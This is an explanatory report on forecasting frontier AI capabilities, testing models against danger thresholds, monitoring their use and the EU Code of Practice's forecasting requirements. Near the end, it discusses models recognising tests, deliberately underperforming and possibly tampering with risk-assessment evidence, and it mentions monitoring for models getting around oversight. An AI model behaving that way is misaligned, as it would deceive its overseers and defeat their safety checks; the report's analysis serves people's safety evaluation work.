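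Forecasts based on test scores will also be too low if the tests fail to bring out a model's full ability, a problem known as weak elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. If a later team tests more thoroughly, part of any apparent jump in ability will come from the better testing.

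A test on which models already score 94 per cent is almost useless for forecasting what the next model will be able to do. Forecasters then need a harder test, for which they have no past scores.

### From short tasks to long ones

METR's time horizon avoids that ceiling, at least in principle, because tasks can always be made longer. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter version. A 50 per cent horizon of three hours means that the model is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

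Forecasters typically assume that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. A horizon of *H* hours that doubles every *d* months will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. Small differences in *d* soon matter. According to Todd, models reached an 80 per cent horizon of three hours in April 2026. That would grow to six hours by the end of the year if it doubled every eight months, and to twelve if it doubled every four.

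The measure is easier to grasp than a benchmark score, and it gives some indication of how long a model could work without supervision. But a model that can do a day's programming can't necessarily do a day's work in a biology laboratory. Long tasks are also expensive to measure, since somebody has to pay experts to spend days on each one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. A developer's measurements therefore become less precise as its models approach the abilities it most wants to forecast.

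### One scale for many tests

Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, and benchmarks go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine results from different benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and estimates the values that best fit the known scores. In the simplest version, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, their shared results on B put all three benchmarks on a single scale.

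The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and every other score relative to those. Epoch AI warns that a single score is meaningless on its own, and that linear growth on the index need not mean linear growth in anything else people care about. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, but this conversion is risky to rely on. Combined with the index's trend of 14 points a year, it implies a doubling every 4.3 months, which would turn April's three-hour time horizon into about eleven hours by December. Todd had forecast six hours and in October considered that forecast on track.

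The trend was steady for a while. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At the usual rate, the best score would have risen by 5.8 points in five months, to about 168 in early November. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174. The best score had risen twice as much as the trend implied and was about five months ahead of it.

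A surplus of nearly 6 points is larger than the usual error, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 extended about 3 points either way. But it is hard to tell from one jump whether it is noise or the start of faster progress. It would have been equally hard in April 2024, the month to which Epoch AI later dated a 90 per cent acceleration of the index. Epoch AI also dated a 40 per cent acceleration of the time-horizon trend to October 2024.

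Outsiders face a further delay because they can only score models they can use. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last was well above Fable 5.2. Anthropic can place such models on its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's reports, this version relies on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch's and outsiders can't recompute them.

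A more serious limitation for safety work is that an index averages over many skills, while a capability threshold concerns one. A model's overall score could follow the trend exactly while its virology skills were far ahead of it. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

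### Asking people

Extending a trend can't predict some events, such as AI's first proof of a famous theorem, because the count stays at zero until they happen. Forecasters can still estimate their probability. In structured forecasting, the organisers write a question with a date and an exact test of what counts, collect probabilities from many people, and score them once the answer is known.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by December 2027. By his own account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That would make his score (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, whereas someone who had said 50 per cent would score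 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score heavily, which is what a safety team should want.

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Epoch AI had earlier checked the median answers to a survey about progress in 2025. The table combines results from both.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
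| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
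| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 | Todd |

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would take six months, a listener should have expected six to 18. This record makes it harder to dismiss their statements as marketing. They have a motive to exaggerate, but they had also seen models that the other forecasters had not.

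Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath shows that general knowledge of the field can be of little help. In August 2025 he forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026, which was lower than the figure the survey had already given for the end of 2025, although he was more bullish than most of the other panellists.

The survey's rows are the most relevant to forecasts of danger. Its median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, the only test of hacking. One miss is not enough to show that people systematically underestimate dangerous abilities, but a company that had planned its cyber safeguards around that median would have been underprepared. The literature also contains far more checked forecasts of general ability than of abilities that could be used as weapons.

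The rows in the table are not all separate evidence, because a single wrong guess about the trend can produce many misses. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun the year before would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who responds to the table by doubling every estimate could easily overshoot, because the errors did not all go in the same direction. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high, and events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of extremely rapid progress.

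For a safety team, underestimating the pace of progress is more dangerous than overestimating it. If progress is slower than forecast, safeguards are ready early. If it is 90 per cent faster, as it was on the Epoch index after April 2024, a threshold that seemed 18 months away arrives in less than ten. A developer should therefore plan around the early end of its forecast range, such as the date by which it sees a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, rather than the median.

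### How long does a safety margin last?

Forecasts become commitments when a developer uses them to set a safety margin. Developers have mostly expressed such margins in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and this year's with 6 × 10²⁵, using new methods that need only a third as many operations to reach a given loss. Last year's methods would have needed 18 × 10²⁵ operations for the same result, so effective compute has grown ninefold.

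Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in a post reported by 机器之心 that people tend to overestimate how much computation goes into the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A forecast based on raw computation alone could easily have missed those advances.

Let *g* be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year, and *B* the safety margin, the ratio between the dangerous level and the level that triggers a warning. After *t* years, effective compute has grown by *g*ᵗ. The margin is gone when *g*ᵗ = *B*, so in months it lasts

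*T* = 12 × ln(*B*) / ln(*g*)

With the sixfold margin from Anthropic's first policy, *T* is about 9.8 months if yearly growth is ninefold and about 4.9 months if it is 81-fold. Anthropic uses both rates in its current policy to illustrate what a doubled pace of progress would mean for its automated-research threshold. Neither rate is a measurement of its actual progress.

The company's Risk Reports may be up to six months apart. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in that time, so a sixfold margin between the warning level and the dangerous level is more than enough. If it grows 81-fold a year, it rises ninefold in six months, and a model can go from just below the warning level to past the dangerous one between two reports.

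The margin has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards after a warning, as well as the time between tests. If tests come every six months and the safeguards need another four, the margin has to last ten months. Even at ninefold annual growth, that requires a margin of about 6.2, slightly more than Anthropic had. At 81-fold growth, it requires 39, which would put the warning level so low that nearly every new model would set it off. Few developers would accept that, so a company whose progress was speeding up would have to test more often or prepare its safeguards before any warning came.

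The result also depends on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary a good deal. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, twice the figure in Anthropic's illustration. If computation still triples each year, *g* is 18 and a sixfold margin lasts 7.4 months. A company can measure its own growth better than outsiders can, but perhaps not much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

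*B* is even harder to determine. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not predict its sixfold margin with confidence, and that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish the margin at all, relying instead on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

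That admission was candid, and it makes the original promise look odd, because for a year the number six had implied more precision than anyone at the company could deliver. The formula above has the same problem. It is useful for showing how quickly a margin shrinks when progress accelerates, but its result is no more precise than *B*, which is a guess. And if a company estimates its efficiency gains from pretraining loss, a leap like the one from GPT-4o to o3 would use up almost none of the calculated margin.

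### Forecasting harm

All of these methods forecast what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on its users, their access to it, its safeguards and the defences outside it.

In an invented example, 200 people a year seriously try to use a model to make a weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent. If safeguards stop 95 per cent of them from getting any help, the model adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.9 successful attempts a year. If thieves publish the model's weights and the safeguards no longer work, it adds 200 × 0.09 = 18. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of them would miss the twentyfold difference in harm.

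Developers can measure part of the danger in advance with threat simulations. In those the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices work through a harmless version of an attack's main steps, some with a model and some without, and testers compare how many succeed. The results reflect real danger better than an exam score does because they include users' confusion and mistakes, but they don't show how many people would attempt an attack.

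The recent record suggests that forecasting AI's effects on society is a separate problem from forecasting its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters badly underestimated how well models would do on benchmarks, but they correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Institutions and habits changed more slowly than the models did. This is little reassurance about weapons, because one competent group may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas most of an economy has to adopt a technology before it shows up in GDP.

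Forecasts of harm are also much harder to check than forecasts of capability. If a developer says there is a 60 per cent chance that its next model will cross a capability threshold, tests will show within months whether it did, and a series of such forecasts will show whether the developer's percentages are reliable. But suppose the developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when the true risk is 1 in 20. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would still be 95 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent if the developer were right. Over ten years the chances would be 60 and 99 per cent, so even a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the developer's estimate was right.

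## How do tests and monitoring give early warning of a dangerous capability?

Because forecasts can be badly wrong, developers also test each model as they build it. They start with cheap automated tests and move to slow, expensive studies if the first results look worrying. Suppose a company training a new model wants to know whether it could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, places that ability in the second of three tiers. The first tier covers help with known methods of attack, and the third includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help.

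### When to test

A company that waits until its model is finished to test it may learn of a danger only days before the planned release. Testing during development, at points set by the computation used, the time elapsed or the stage of development, gives more notice. Computation alone is a poor guide because staff can make a trained model much more capable by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. From October 2024, Anthropic therefore required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. Its current policy has no such schedule.

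When a new model is weaker than one a company has already assessed, the company can save work by relying on the earlier assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, and concludes that the model was no more capable than the company's best existing model. This shortcut is reasonable, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model.

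### How elicitation decides the result

A hypothetical company has 100 hacking exercises that a computer can run and mark. Before testing, the safety team decides that a score of 60 per cent will trigger a closer study. In the first run, the model gets a plain instruction and one attempt at each exercise, and solves 45. In the second, the same model gets standard hacking tools and four attempts at each, and solves 62. After the first result, the model would have continued towards release, but after the second it goes to a panel of experts.

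Extra attempts and tools could together account for the 17 extra points. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the exercises, has a one-in-four chance on another 20, and cannot solve the last 40 without tools. With one attempt at each, its expected score is 40 + 20 × 0.25 = 45. With four attempts, its chance of solving each of the 20 uncertain exercises at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent, which raises the score to about 54. If tools let it solve eight of the last 40, the score rises to about 62. Extra attempts alone would have given 54 and tools alone 53, so a team that tried only one of them would have reported a score below the trigger.

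Whether it is fair to count the best of a model's four attempts depends on the danger being tested. An attacker can run four pieces of code and see which one works, but a novice with four different answers to a question about laboratory technique may be unable to tell which is right, so a biology test that counted the best of four would exaggerate the danger.

A hundred exercises is also a small sample. The score could easily have been five points higher or lower on a different hundred of the same difficulty, so 58 and 62 are nearly the same result. A company that sets its trigger well below the level it thinks dangerous can tolerate that much noise.

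Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, with scores fixed in advance that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, since outsiders may later find better ways to use it. Anthropic's first policy set a numerical level of effort, such as using 1 per cent of computation for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. The new requirement better describes what matters, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a percentage.

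Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because fixed tests can miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Since 2024 it has instead asked its staff to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. Staff write this argument after they have seen the scores, often with a release date approaching, so it is easier to adjust to reach a desired conclusion than a trigger chosen in advance, although such a trigger is cruder.

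### Why a low score tells more than a high one

In its framework, OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't necessarily mean it has. This is because a test usually covers only part of what an attacker needs. A model that can't find a planted flaw in a practice system is unlikely to break into a real one, but a model that finds the flaw may still fail to stay hidden or to adapt when the defenders respond.

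In a hypothetical group of 100 models at this stage of development, 10 have the dangerous ability. On the test, 98 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the harmless ones score above the trigger. A model that scores below the trigger then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 27 per cent for one that scores above it. A score above the trigger is therefore enough to justify closer examination but far from proof that the model is dangerous.

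The low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities well. If poor elicitation means that only 60 per cent of dangerous models reach the trigger, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous rises from 0.3 to 6 per cent. OpenAI's two principles are therefore in tension. A score that is only a lower bound can't rule out a dangerous capability by itself, so a developer that wants to use it that way must also show that better elicitation would not have changed the result.

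A model can outscore experts on a biology test without being judged extremely dangerous. *Monday AI Radar 23* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 beat all the human experts on several tests, including the Virology Capability Test, which measures practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. The newsletter describes the test as a good but imperfect proxy for tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. It also says that no model had yet crossed the threshold of extremely dangerous biological ability.

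### Experts and novices

Once a model has passed the trigger, the company needs evidence that an automated test can't supply. Specialists can test the model on more realistic tasks. In the invented case, they might give it a realistic copy of a company network, with defenders who react, and see how far it gets and where it needs help. OpenAI lists red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists and costly evaluations by outside organisations as ways to check the results of automated tests.

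Expert testers can tell whether a model's answers are good, but not whether a beginner could use them. Researchers test that with uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Participants attempted a range of knowledge tasks related to biological weapons with help from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices did better with the models but remained quite ineffective, and the results varied between disciplines. Because the tasks tested knowledge, the study can't show how the same people would do in a laboratory. Such studies are also slow, and newer models have long since replaced the ones in this study.

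The size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year makes it possible to track the total increase in danger. If 5 per cent of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with last year's model and 18 per cent with the new one, the new model adds 13 percentage points compared with 2021 but only 3 compared with last year. A developer that used only the previous year's model as its baseline could report a similarly small step every year while the total danger kept growing.

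Developers cannot fully study some dangers through either kind of study. OpenAI says that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how to make nuclear weapons, so it concentrates on biological and chemical threats and consults national security experts about the rest.

### Deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold

Developers use judgment rather than a formula to turn these results into a decision. OpenAI describes the last step as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise uses its early-warning tests as part of a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* separates the risk of the model itself from the risk that remains after safeguards. This is useful because a company confident in its filters may otherwise be tempted to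 play down what the underlying model can do.

The evidence will often be inconclusive. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold, without direct evidence that it was, because it could not rule this out. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 50 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one, then safeguards that work are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. With the invented figures above, that includes every model that scores above the trigger, and every model that scores below it in a badly run test.

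Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. A developer that waited for proof would have acted weeks later.

This caution means that legitimate biologists and security researchers lose useful help whenever a company adds safeguards that the model didn't need. It also gives the company a strong reason to care how it words the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August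 2026, Anthropic said its models might significantly help people trying to make such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. It would have been hard to rule out that the models met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording more closely tracks the danger it is worried about, and substituting for an expert probably does describe that danger better. Still, the change in wording meant that the same evidence could lead to a different conclusion.

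### Watching the model in use

In the invented case, the experts find that the model breaks into systems easily but is soon detected, and the company decides to release it with safeguards. That decision depends on the model's weakness, which someone outside the company may find a way around next month. Under OpenAI's framework, the company records its reasons for accepting a risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Monitoring can then show whether those conditions have arisen, and the company can reopen the decision.

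Developers monitor public use mainly with classifiers, programs that sort messages into harmful and harmless. The difficulty is the number of messages. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. If 100 of 10 million daily conversations were dangerous, a first model that caught 95 of them but also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag about 100,000 conversations, far too many for people to read. If the second model also caught 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations it received and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, roughly 1,100 would remain, about 90 of them dangerous. Human reviewers could manage that number. However, this calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, and two models from the same company may well miss the same dangerous conversations.

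Internal deployment needs its own monitoring, because staff often use a model before the public does and with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes automated systems that review staff use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and examine proposed changes to shared code. The company also counts what employees notice during ordinary work as monitoring. The review of Claude Code use happens afterwards, so it may reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but can't prevent the first instance. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

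For some dangers, monitoring is the main source of warning. OpenAI says that monitoring after release is more useful than testing beforehand against harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway an election. That may be true, since the effect of a campaign depends heavily on who runs it and whom it targets. But if developers rely on monitoring, the first sign of the danger will be an attempt to manipulate real people.

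### The case of automated AI research

Hacking ability is easier to test than the ability to do AI research, because every hacking exercise has a right answer. No existing test shows whether a model could do the work of an AI laboratory, although two of the largest developers have thresholds for roughly that ability. This gap matters because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner than anyone had planned for.

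Anthropic's threshold is met if either models could replace its research staff at competitive cost or the pace of AI progress doubles. The first condition concerns what models can do, while the second depends on what happens when a company uses them.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. A research project might take ten months, with four spent on the staff's own work and six on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff twice as fast, the project takes eight months, so the pace rises by only a quarter. If AI does the staff's work instantly, the project still takes six months. To double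 the pace, AI would also have to cut the waiting, perhaps by choosing better experiments so that the company needs fewer.

Growth in computation makes the second part of the threshold even harder to meet. In Anthropic's illustration, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so double the pace means an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, they would become nine times as efficient in a year. With computation still tripling, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which means improving three times as fast as usual. A company could therefore hand over much of its research to AI without coming near that part of the threshold.

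Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model scored near the top of the range on most of the tests of autonomy. Part of the remaining evidence was a survey asking staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

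Staff know the work better than any outsider, so their opinion is useful, but they work for the company whose model they are judging, and two colleagues may mean quite different things by "replace". Anthropic supplemented their answers by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which is roughly what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI applied the same caution to Astra, but Anthropic's approach was much less disruptive because writing a report doesn't delay a release by much.

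The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the rewritten policy. According to hugobowne's summary of the results in *Section 2*, the company put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on its overall view of the risk. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but had to rely on judgement because Mythos Preview had saturated many of the concrete tests.

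The problem had worsened by August. Axios reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" of an internal model, called Model 2, than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Anthropic then had to look at its own pace of work, and judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. METR, which had more access than the public, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on models it expected to build.

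### Is research speeding up?

The easiest figure to collect is the share of code that AI writes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that in June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems. A high share doesn't show that a laboratory is close to automating its research, because research involves more than writing code, and people tend to produce more code when it takes less effort. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, found that some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers already had.

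Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated research from end to end. AI had begun to automate some parts of the research, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

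The share of changes that need a human loosely measures the replacement part of Anthropic's threshold, and the index loosely measures the pace part. Both are better measures than the share of code, but neither is very good. A change counts as needing a human whether somebody corrected one line or designed the whole thing, so the 88 per cent figure could stay the same while the human contribution shrank to almost nothing. The index can only show a faster pace after a laboratory has finished the models that result from it, and by then the research methods may have changed again.

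A clear rise in the index would not show what caused it. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computation and organisational investment, which is possible. By the numbers in Anthropic's illustration, a company that increased its computation sixfold in a year instead of threefold, while its methods improved at the usual pace, would gain 18-fold instead of ninefold. That is about a third faster than normal, without any help from AI. But a company that buys more chips usually gives its researchers better AI tools in the same year, and it can't rerun the year without them to see which made the difference.

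Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The interview and the report may be compatible, if much changed in those weeks or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. To judge which is more accurate, an outsider would need the index scores, the computation used for each model and a description of what the humans did.

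### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Saturated tests are a problem for every threshold. In the invented example, 30 per cent of harmless models scored above the trigger. Once models have improved until 95 per cent of harmless ones do, a high score raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 10.3 per cent. Almost no model then scores low, so the test can't rule out danger either. A company that treats every high-scoring model as dangerous must add its strongest safeguards to each new release, and will face growing pressure to write a harder test, raise the threshold or rely on judgement. A harder test is the best of these options, but experts need time to write it and people need time to try it, while the next model is already in training.

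Models can also recognise that they are taking a test, and may behave better during it than they would in ordinary use. A model may also hold back its full ability, in which case a low score doesn't rule out a dangerous capability. Better prompting may not fix this, because elicitation assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Google DeepMind devotes part of its assessment of chemical and biological risks to awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

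The best approach so far is to combine several kinds of evidence. A company can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs that it is being examined. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic plans to do this, and to have people try to fool its auditing methods to find out whether those methods would catch a real problem. These checks are new, and a clean result from them is weaker evidence than one from a test that the model could not have recognised as a test.

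Tests for dangerous capabilities will become harder to trust as AI takes over more of the work. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessments by the time models can automate research. It recommends that developers then allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with key evidence. A developer in that position would need people who can still check the tests by hand, even though employing them would by then be slow and expensive compared with asking the model.

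## What do laws and government agreements add to the pledges?

The European Union asks developers for a written estimate of when their models will reach the next level of danger, which their own policies mostly leave out. The request is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Act, anyone who offers a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Signing the Code gives a developer an agreed way to show that it complies with the Act. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show it some other way. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic,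 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### A forecast for each risk

The Code uses risk tiers much as company policies use capability thresholds. Each company writes its own tiers, but it must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that its models have not yet reached. Companies must always set tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

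Measure 1.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to forecast when their models will pass certain risk tiers. For each risk divided into tiers, a company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts produced together with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

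Suppose a company defines three tiers of cyberattack capability and its best model is at tier 1. It could satisfy the Code with an entry like this: "We put the chance of having a tier 2 model at 15 per cent by June 2027, 50 per cent by March 2028 and 85 per cent by December 2029. We assume that our effective compute keeps growing ninefold a year. A large gain from reinforcement learning could bring these dates forward by nine months." A regulator can later compare the forecast with what happened, and can question the growth assumption long before any of the dates arrive.

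A less helpful company could give a forecast as wide as "between 2027 and 2035". The Code sets no limit on the width of a range and no penalty for a wrong forecast. The company would still have to justify being so vague, which would be harder if a rival with similar models had given a range of 18 months. A company can also make its forecast less useful by spacing its tiers so far apart that the next one is always years away.

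Three other measures connect the forecast to what the company does. Measure 1.3 requires the company to assess its whole framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. In the invented case, a company doing its assessment in December 2026 would look ahead to December 2027, when it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that it will have a tier 2 model. The company could hardly conclude that a framework with no working safeguards for tier 2 was adequate. The assessment must also list any times the company failed to follow its framework, with the reasons.

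Under Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, companies should use "best efforts" to gather information relevant to the timelines. For instance, if users found a way to make the tier 1 model perform almost at tier 2, the company should move its dates earlier. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of general trends, such as algorithmic efficiency and the use of computation, among the ways to study a risk.

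Measure 4.2 is the strictest. A company may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for error and for later gains in capability. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the company must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before it proceeds. A company may therefore have to act on a forecast, before any test has found the danger. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are similar, but they depend on a test result.

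The word "soon" weakens Measure 4.2. A company that sees a one-in-three chance of reaching tier 2 within a year could argue that this is neither soon nor foreseeable enough, and the Code gives no number to settle the question. The company also writes the criteria for what is acceptable, although it has to justify them.

The Code also asks for a shorter-range forecast. Before releasing a model, a company must send a Model Report that describes, among other things, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how its more advanced models may differ in abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans for them. It must also report discoveries of wider significance, such as a scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months. These forecasts are less ambitious than the tier estimates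 but should be much easier to check, because the next report arrives soon enough for the same officials to compare the two.

### Who sees the forecasts?

A company must send its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. It must send the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The company may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it.

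The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. That wording does not guarantee that the public version will include a timeline.

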